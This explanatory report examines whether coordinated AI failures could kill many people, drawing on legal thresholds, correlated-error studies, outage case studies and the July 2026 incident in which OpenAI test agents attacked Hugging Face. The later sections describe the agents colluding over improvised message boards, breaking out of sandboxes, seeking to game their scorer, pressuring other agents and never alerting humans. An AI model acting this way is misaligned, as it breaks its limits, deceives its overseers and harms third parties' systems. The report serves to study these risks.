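# Mass deaths from coordinated AI failure, and whether such a catastrophe can be bounded, forecast or prevented

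## What counts as an AI catastrophe, and how many machines could fail at once

In a coordinated AI failure, many AI systems malfunction or misbehave in the same period because of a shared cause, a chain reaction or joint action. These systems include chatbots, medical software and agents. Agents are AI models that use tools, such as a web browser or a company's email, to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but only a handful of developers have trained the most capable models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025.

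No AI failure on record has killed thousands of people. The evidence on whether AI systems could fail together and kill thousands or millions, and whether anyone could foresee or prevent it, consists of smaller incidents, models, surveys of experts and argument. The UN panel warned in July 2026 that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was more guarded in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Neither statement includes a death toll, and people use the word "catastrophe" for events that differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred million.

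### The sizes of catastrophe

California has one of the lowest bars. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property damage, in "a single incident". The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

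- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or, for a human, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

That wording fits coordinated failure badly. If a faulty update made the same medical model recommend a wrong dose in a thousand hospitals, and three patients died in each, three thousand people would be dead. But lawyers could argue over whether a thousand hospitals count as a single incident, and an ordinary malfunction does not obviously match any of the three kinds of conduct. If the hospitals ran a small model, trained with less computing power, the definition would not cover the case.

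The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) has the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so its threshold is also more than 50 people. Some commentary still gives a figure of 100, which comes from the 2025 text that the final version replaced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the earlier threshold for a "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

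OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set a higher threshold in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. The framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate risks on a five-step scale whose top step, "catastrophic", begins at a million deaths. Writers on global catastrophic risk often set the threshold at 10 million deaths.

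| Source of the definition | Term | People | Alternative trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; RAISE Act as enacted | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion in property damage |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Critical harm | 100 or more | $1 billion in damages |
| OpenAI | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion, or civilization-scale intangible harm |
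| Writers on global risk | Global catastrophe | Often 10 million deaths | Varies |
| Forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues use for comparison | Catastrophe | 800 million deaths | None given |
| Common usage | Extinction | Everyone, about 8 billion | None |

An event that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, it would be "substantial", the label for 1 to 99 casualties, two steps below the top. The two definitions also differ in how they weigh financial damage against deaths. SB 53's thresholds work out to $20 million of damage for each person killed or injured, while those on the experts' scale work out to $100,000 for each death. An expert could therefore have given a high probability of catastrophe while thinking only of financial losses, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have concentrated on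 one kind of harm.

So "a 10% chance of catastrophe" can't be interpreted unless catastrophe is defined. Those experts put the chance of reaching the top step within five years at 10% or more for most of the risks they rated. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, also gave a figure above 10%, in a post quoted by the Hindustan Times, but he meant AI killing all humans within the next decade. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, in the lectures published as Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. A takeover does not specify a death toll. Because these estimates cover different events, none confirms or contradicts another. A usable estimate needs an event, a toll, a period and an assumption about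 what people do in the meantime. The plainer term "mass-casualty event", for an event or linked series of events that kills or seriously injures many people, avoids some of the confusion if the number of casualties is stated.

### Three routes to failing together

**Common cause.** One fault can disable several systems that their designers expected to fail independently. A hospital might have three automated safety checks, each of which misses a dangerous prescription once in a hundred times. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same prescription once in a million times. If all three run on the same underlying model and an unusual drug name confuses it, they can all miss together as often as once in a hundred times, and a fourth check of the same kind would not help. The number of machines that fail then depends on how many copies are in use. The closest thing to an observed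 case involves sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to reinforce what users already believe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI links it to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The panel does not trace those deaths to a single fault, and they are far from a mass-casualty event.

In a **cascade**, the systems need not share a fault, because each failed system overloads or misleads the next. Suppose one electricity operator's forecasting software underestimates demand, and a line overloads and shuts off. Power shifts to the neighbouring networks. Their control software responds correctly to what it measures and reroutes the load, but this overloads more lines. How far the failure spreads depends on how tightly the networks are connected and how soon someone separates them.

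**Joint action.** This route has a real example. In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on hundreds of copies of its agents in separate sandboxes (closed test environments), and its staff expected each agent to work alone. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that the agents found a way to communicate, divided the labour and shared discoveries. Many of them reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps, according to the summary of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The known damage was to computer systems at the two companies.

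Hundreds of agents have already acted together, and nobody has established an upper limit. In his lectures, Christiano raises the prospect of billions of agents before long, but this prediction doesn't cover how many of them would cooperate. The number of machines is also a poor guide to the number of deaths. Hundreds of agents took part in the July incident without a reported casualty, while one program in charge of a chemical plant might be enough to cause a disaster.

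The routes also overlap. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage from the UN panel's brief on the incident, in which the experts list simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Agents built from one model also share their training, so their joint action may have a common cause. The routes are still worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. Running several unrelated models helps against a common fault but does little against a cascade, where the remedy is to cut connections.

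### Loss of control

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts autonomously. It also lists three conditions that Bengio says researchers have long associated with loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says that all three were present in the Hugging Face incident. The panel adds that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders, but it does not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one.

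That definition doesn't include a death toll, and loss of control is neither necessary nor sufficient for mass deaths. In the example of the faulty medical update, each hospital could switch its software off at any moment, but patients would die because nobody noticed the fault in time. People can also lose control of agents that then do nothing worse than cheat on a test.

Some of the public disagreement over whether loss of control has already happened is as much about what the term means as about the facts. The Hindustan Times reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events". He was referring to the July incident. John Thickstun of Cornell University says in Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that uncontrollable AI has not come to pass. He means a rapid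 rise in machine intelligence until humans can no longer control it at all, so both can be right. Thickstun also thinks that AI companies have a commercial interest in making their systems sound formidable. That is a fair reason to prefer outside investigations to company announcements, but the July breach was still real.

### Expected harm, fat tails and three different tasks

Probability is how likely an event is, and severity is how much harm it does. Expected harm combines the two by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its harm and adding up the results. In a hypothetical example, a 10% yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people has an expected harm of 5 deaths a year. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people has an expected harm of 100 deaths a year, which is twenty times as high even though the accident is a thousand times less likely.

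Car crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but only a few at a time, so last year's total is a good guide to next year's. By contrast, a handful of very large pandemics account for much of the total deaths from pandemics. Statisticians call this pattern a fat tail. Suppose that each tenfold rise in the death toll made an event ten times rarer. Events that kill a hundred people, a thousand, ten thousand and so on would then each add the same amount to expected harm, and the total would depend largely on how large the largest possible event was. If each tenfold rise made events a hundred times rarer, small events would account for most of the expected harm, and the size of the largest would hardly matter.

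Nobody has the data to say which pattern AI failures follow. The argument for a fat tail is that a single fault can reach very many people through copies of one model and connections between systems. This is plausible, but it describes a mechanism rather than measured failures. Thirty years without such a disaster would not settle the question either, because that would be 99.7% likely even if the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000.

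Discussions of AI catastrophe tend to confuse bounding harm with forecasting or preventing it. Bounding means establishing a maximum harm. A program that sorts X-rays at one hospital, on a computer with no network connection, can hurt only the patients whose scans it reads. For an agent with internet access, any such limit rests on assumptions about what the agent cannot or will not do. The assumption that OpenAI's sandboxes would contain agents proved wrong in July 2026. Instructions are also a weak basis for a limit, because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds no scientific guarantee that agents will obey them. In his remark about guarantees, Bengio denies that anyone has a proven limit, but he leaves open whether a catastrophe is likely.

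Forecasting means putting a probability on a defined event in a defined period. This requires evidence, but the panel describes a dilemma in which governments may have to decide before the evidence exists, because waiting for it would be too late. Company capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards, stand in for such probabilities. Even a good forecast would not bound the number of deaths. If the probability of a thousand deaths is correctly put at 1%, a million deaths could still be possible.

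Preventing a catastrophe means making it less likely or smaller, which is possible without bounding or forecasting it. A hospital that keeps paper dosing charts and trains its nurses to check the software against them has reduced the harm from a bad update without knowing how probable one is.

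## How shared models and infrastructure make separate systems fail together

Systems can fail together without any contact between them and without anyone intending it. Suppose two hospitals in different countries buy dosing assistants from different companies, but both assistants are built on the same model. If the model's developer releases a faulty version overnight, both assistants start giving wrong doses the next morning. Systems can also fail together because they share training data, a supplier, a cloud region (a group of data centres serving one area) or a channel for software updates. Researchers call heavy reliance on the same algorithms or components "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with fields planted with a single crop.

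### Why backups protect less than their number suggests

The hospital's three prescription checks were either fully independent or shared the same blind spot. Most real systems fall somewhere between those extremes, and reliability engineers have a simple model for that, called the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that any one safeguard fails. The model assigns a fraction β of those failures to causes that disable every safeguard at once, and treats the rest as independent. For three safeguards, the probability that all fail is then approximately

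P = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

With Q = 0.01, as for the hospital's checks, and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.0000007. All three safeguards therefore fail together about one time in a thousand. That is a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though only one in ten individual failures has a common cause.

Nearly all of that risk comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of safeguards. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower the total risk by less than 0.1%, while halving β would halve it. Independent misses would cause as many joint failures as shared causes only if β fell to about 1 in 10,000.

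This crude model assumes that a common cause disables every safeguard, while a real one might disable two out of three. Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from long records of failures, but no comparable records exist for AI safeguards, so the 0.1 here is only an illustration.

### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

If AI systems from different companies made different mistakes, β would be small for anyone who combined them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true of more than 350 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. Stanford's leaderboard, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that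 both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

Each question on Helm has three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if they picked at random. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related.

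Models from the same developer agreed on their errors more often, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they shared neither. The regression results for Helm imply that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agree on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair, while sharing a developer adds only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer adds more than accuracy does, about 7 points compared with 5. A buyer who picks the best model from each of several companies may still get less variety than the number of companies suggests.

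The 60% figure describes how often two models agree when both have erred, so it is not a value of β, which depends on how often they err at the same time. It matters more for voting, because two models that make the same mistake outvote a third that gets the answer right. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. Where the key is wrong, two good models will both give the correct answer, and the study will count it as a shared error. This would inflate the figures most for accurate models, which make few real errors.

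Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already reported that wrong answers were systematically correlated across models, and Kim and colleagues cite concurrent work by Goel and others in which more capable models made more similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses forecasts instead of exam questions. It compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three rival companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes are now known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as explanations.

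This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two programs that independently drew random probabilities between 30% and 70% would have an error correlation of about 0.95 if half the events happened. The forecasts also show signs that some answers had leaked into the models' training data. GPT-4o and the models that Kim and colleagues tested are now far behind the best models, so it is unclear how similar current models' errors are.

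Shared errors tend to fall on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews when each employer used a randomly chosen language model, compared with about 0.3% if employers ranked applicants at random. Random ranking is an extreme comparison, because even good recruiters working independently would turn down many of the same people. A study led by Rishi Bommasani, described in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), avoids this problem by checking predictions against correct answers. The team tested nine commercial systems for text, images and speech, from companies including Amazon and Google, on 1.7 million data points. The systems for a given task all failed or all succeeded together more often than expected. When one of them improved, the gains went mainly to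 people whom the others already classified correctly.

### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

Within a single AI system, developers also layer alignment techniques (methods of training or adjusting an AI to act as people intend), hoping that if one fails, another will work. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten techniques which each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Under the beta-factor model with β = 0.1, all ten would fail together about 1% of the time.

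Dung and Mai judged seven techniques against seven failure modes, by which they mean conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The seven conditions are:

- developers who can't or won't bear the cost of safety;
- AI capabilities that become extreme or jump suddenly;
- deceptive tendencies that emerge early in training;
- collusion between AI systems;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave much more widely;
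- tasks for which judging an answer is not much easier than producing it;
- dangerous generalisation, in which good behaviour during training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Humans judge a model's outputs, and developers train it towards those they prefer | 5 | 0 |
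| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI does the judging, following written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | AIs argue opposing sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Iterated amplification | A human splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains them on the results | 2 | 0 |
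| Scientist AI | Developers build an AI to explain and answer questions without pursuing goals | 1 | 2 |

RLHF is a standard part of training today's models. Every condition that threatens it also threatens AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so on this analysis neither would compensate if RLHF failed. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because the only failure mode they clearly share is dangerous generalisation, which applies to every technique except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses on paper, but to use them developers would have to accept less capable or more expensive systems.

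These verdicts rest on argument, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Some are shaky. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. Two techniques with the same failure modes could also fail on different occasions, since each condition makes failure possible but not certain. The analysis gives a reason to expect a high β for the cheapest techniques, but no way to calculate it.

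### The CrowdStrike outage

The clearest real example of one fault reaching thousands of separate organisations involved ordinary software. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a defective update to its Falcon security program that crashed computers around the world. Microsoft later estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all those running Windows.

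The affected organizations had little in common apart from the update. Four US airlines stopped flights, and the Australian government linked outages at Australian banks, media and telecoms companies to CrowdStrike. NBC 5 Chicago's *What's impacted by the worldwide tech outage?* reported that the University of Chicago Medical Center had lost its connections to computer systems and servers. The hospital restored most of its critical systems that day and expected the rest to take several more hours. Two other Chicago hospital systems reported problems but little effect on patients. The hospitals made these statements the same day, when they might not have known about every delayed test or treatment.

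The episode is a useful natural experiment because some of CrowdStrike's customers escaped it. The company's chief executive, George Kurtz, traced the fault to a single update for Windows computers, and machines running Mac or Linux were unaffected, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *Widespread technology outage grounds flights, disrupts other services in Chicago area*. Sharing a supplier was therefore not enough to bring a computer down, because it also had to receive the same update.

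A crashed computer is easy to notice, but a language model with a comparable defect might keep producing fluent answers. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that several AI agents with the same flaw can appear to confirm one another. The institute suggests treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar situation as a possible warning sign.

Even though the crashes were visible, people struggled to tell which failures shared a cause. Microsoft had had a separate cloud outage just beforehand, and US airlines grounded flights less than an hour after the company said it had fixed the problem. BusinessLIVE's *Cyber outage grounds flights and hits media, financial and telecoms* (2024) noted at the time that it was unclear whether all the reported outages were related to CrowdStrike.

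### The November 2026 outages

A series of failures in November 2026 made it easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming a common cause where there may be none. Microsoft's email service went down on November 12, flights across the United States stopped on November 13, and United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had outages on November 16. Travellers interviewed for CNA's *Could everything be broken?* wondered about a cyberattack. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible, but he also described the incidents as individually unrelated.

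Microsoft denied any connection with AI or agents, but its explanation, reported in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*, is an example of a common cause setting off a cascade. In July the company had begun installing a software fix on the servers of a gateway that handles traffic for Outlook and other services. The fix contained a defect that could make a server unresponsive under certain loads. Tests missed the defect because they focused on weaker hardware, and it did no harm for more than three months. Then Teams, Microsoft's chat and meetings service, shifted its traffic to the gateway while an unrelated problem had taken nearly 14% of its capacity offline.

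As servers began to fail, Microsoft's traffic software sent users to healthy ones, as it normally does. Spare servers are a good defence against a broken machine, but these had the same defect, and the extra load triggered it. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Barriers between different parts of the gateway should have contained the failure, but a separate fault prevented them from working.

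The flight disruption began in a different network. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control, and its contractor L3Harris was installing a router at El Dorado, Arkansas, when a flood of messages caused instability at 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres. The FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. The parties still disagree about the cause, but none of their explanations involves Microsoft. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames the way L3Harris configured the router, while FAA head Bryan Bedford describes a bad installation on a faulty fibre line (KSL, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*).

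JPMorgan Chase attributed its trouble to a software bug in an on-premises hardware system. According to NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages*, customers of other banks had problems when they dealt with Chase, which may explain why complaints about those banks also rose. The FAA said that United's outage began in the airline's own systems. Duffy said he did not know the root cause, and The Straits Times' *United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved* does not give one.

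The evidence for separate causes therefore comes largely from the organisations' own statements, and one cause is undisclosed and another disputed. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* calls the Microsoft, FAA and JPMorgan incidents unrelated. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Series of recent outages, disruptions concerning Georgians*, a business professor at Emory University said only that public information did not indicate a connection. That seems right, and coincidence is more plausible than it feels. If independent major outages happened once every twelve days on average, and the calendar were divided into six-day blocks, a block with four or more outages would occur about once every nine years. Such clusters would be more common still if any six-day stretch counted.

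In both of the best-documented cases, an uneventful record had offered little protection. Microsoft's defect had been in place for over three months, and L3Harris's installation followed 68 others that went without incident, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*. Sixty-eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 4% per installation.

### Would more suppliers help?

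The usual remedy for a common cause of failure is to use a variety of systems. One purpose is to limit how many places fail at once. If a hundred hospitals all use one supplier, whose system has a 1% chance of failing in any year, all hundred lose it together once a century on average, which is equivalent to one hospital a year. If the hospitals are instead divided equally among ten suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the average is still one hospital a year. The chance of at least one supplier failing in a given year rises from 1% to nearly 10%, but each failure affects only ten hospitals, and the chance of losing all hundred in the same year is practically zero.

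Dividing hospitals among ten suppliers therefore makes small failures more frequent and very large ones rarer. This is worthwhile if harm grows faster than the number of hospitals affected, as it would if ambulances had nowhere else to go. It is less worthwhile if the smaller suppliers are less competent, because the average loss would double if each of the ten had a 2% chance of failure instead of 1%.

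US airlines tend to run their own operational systems, and United's outage in November delayed United's flights rather than everyone's (Skores, 2025, *IT outages are plaguing air travel. Here's what to know*). But Eash Sundaram, a former JetBlue technology executive, told Skores that the lack of common systems was a fundamental problem for the industry. He said that airlines build their own software and then leave it without upgrades for years because it works. He would like several airlines to build the core systems together. That could well give them better software with fewer faults, but any remaining fault could affect all of them at once.

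Mixing suppliers within one system has another drawback, because the parts have to work together. If L3Harris is right about the FAA outage, using two different kinds of router caused a failure that using one kind would have avoided. Gradient Institute similarly says that a varied group of AI agents takes deliberate design and may require giving up some consistency or efficiency.

The second purpose of variety is to provide backups that work when the main system fails. In Microsoft's own outage, Teams and several other services recovered early because they could move off the faulty gateway, while the email platform, Exchange Online, could not and stayed down longer.

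For AI, it is hard to know whether a second supplier is an alternative. Two products may run on the same model without their sellers disclosing it, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that even separately built models share many errors. This is a particular problem when one AI checks another. When the same researchers had leading models grade other models' answers, each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company, but it also appeared with other companies' models, so changing supplier would help only somewhat.

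A check that works by a different method is more likely to fail at different times. Gradient Institute recommends human review and fixed rules alongside AI graders. Research described by Stanford HAI provides some evidence for this from medicine. On 656 images of skin lesions, three AI models failed or succeeded together more often than expected for patients with darker skin, and slightly less often than expected for those with lighter skin. Two dermatologists showed no such racial disparity on the same images. They may have had blind spots of their own, but adding a dermatologist would have given a hospital a check without this disparity, which a fourth model might not provide.

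## How AI agents come to act together without authorization

Copies of an AI agent can break the same rule at the same time without a software defect or any communication between them. Suppose a retailer runs a thousand copies of a purchasing agent whose training rewarded full shelves. Then the payment system rejects every order. If one copy gets around its spending limit to keep the shelves full, many others probably will too, because they have the same training and incentive and face the same obstacle.

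Copies of a language model don't behave identically, because they choose their words partly at random, but a large group can still be likely to produce behavior that is rare in any one copy. If each of 30,000 agents independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding and using some forbidden shortcut, three will do so on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. The number stays at around three if the agents can't communicate, but if they can, those three can tell the others, and the total depends on how many read the message and act on it. Agents in contact can also divide up work that no single agent could finish and recruit others to help.

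### Correlated automation failure

Paul Christiano explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) how a great many AI systems could turn against people at once without a plot. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI by searching through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well.
2. Some of these may amount to seeking influence, such as money, access or control. An influence-seeking system would also score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. The scores therefore can't distinguish it from a system that simply does its job.
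3. As long as people can correct failures, influence-seeking systems do best by being useful and looking harmless.
4. Some systems misbehave anyway, and people fix them. If they do this well, there may never be a medium-sized disaster that alarms everyone.
5. Society comes to rely on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system then has more to gain from the aftermath of a collapse than from continued good behaviour.
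6. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few systems misbehave. The disruption puts other systems in situations unlike their training, and they fail as well.

Similarly, in a bank run, depositors who have never met all withdraw their money on the same day because each can see that the bank is about to fail.

The argument depends most on the second step, and Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. The fifth step is also open to challenge, because systems that acted too early would give people a warning, although fixing only those systems would leave in place the ones that were still waiting. The last step could happen without hidden aims, since ordinary software also fails in conditions that nobody tested.

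### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars both try to clear the way for an ambulance and block it. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when trading programs drain a shared resource. In collusion, agents cooperate where people rely on them not to. Stephanie Assad and colleagues, for example, found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose where two local rivals had both adopted pricing software.

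The remedies can work against each other. A channel that lets agents share their plans reduces miscoordination but also gives them a way to collude.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence of collusion between agents comes from the OpenAI security tests of July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the tests appeared on August 26, as did an outside investigation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no fee, but the company could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they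 acknowledge that it could have misled them.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but all of them could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board. Many of the agents had a task that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

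| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first known note for other agents |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain administrator control of the shared service; staff investigate an alert but let the test continue |
| July 4–6 | Heavy agent traffic knocks out the service; engineers discover the break-in and replace the service |
| July 7 | Security tests resume |
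| July 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up new message boards |
| July 10 | An agent finds exposed login credentials for Hugging Face |
| July 11 | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands on them |
| July 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stop at about 1:30 a.m. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
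| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start shutting down the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Replacing the service on July 6 erased the old messages, but within two days agents had built a new message board. About seven hours after the first message on that board, an agent unaware of it started another, which became the main one. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a single research model, so this is good evidence that copies can arrive at the same idea separately. However, OpenAI found that the model's training had overlapped with the earlier message board and had sometimes rewarded agents for improvised communication, so the copies did not start from nothing. The more serious forms of unauthorized communication rose sharply over one training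 run.

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages on the main board. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent with an unusually large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments, parts of which the recipients passed on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Recruiters looked for agents that were about to run out of budget and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. As a result, the group reached milestones that the investigators think no agent of similar ability would have reached alone.

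The agents also often failed to coordinate. They overwrote one another's files, and one accidentally impersonated another. Another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, received none and went ahead.

#### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the code that counted as a correct answer to any of their tasks. They did not simply submit it because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, the scorer that OpenAI used did neither, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the codes. A single mistaken belief, which the board helped to spread, therefore led hundreds of agents to work together on a problem that did not exist.

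Agents searching for information about the scorer went to Hugging Face, which hosted data from related tests. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before an agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Afterwards, over 90% of the 533 agents then active joined in, and the total reached about 700.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding solutions to the tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think understanding the scorer mattered more. They had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools classified around 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer and around 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

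Neither report finds an intention to harm people. In a Fortune article (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, says the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents often acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that made the proposal dropped it.

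No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. If 1,200 people had each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that none of them would report it would have been less than 1 in 100,000. Some agents saw no obvious way to contact anyone, which may partly explain why none did. But adding more copies of a model that rarely reports wrongdoing does not provide the protection that more human witnesses would.

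#### The damage

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine, obtained credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product. Outside Hugging Face, they misused a customer's account at a second company and an application that another customer was running at Modal, a cloud provider. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had notified law enforcement of the intrusion before it knew who was responsible.

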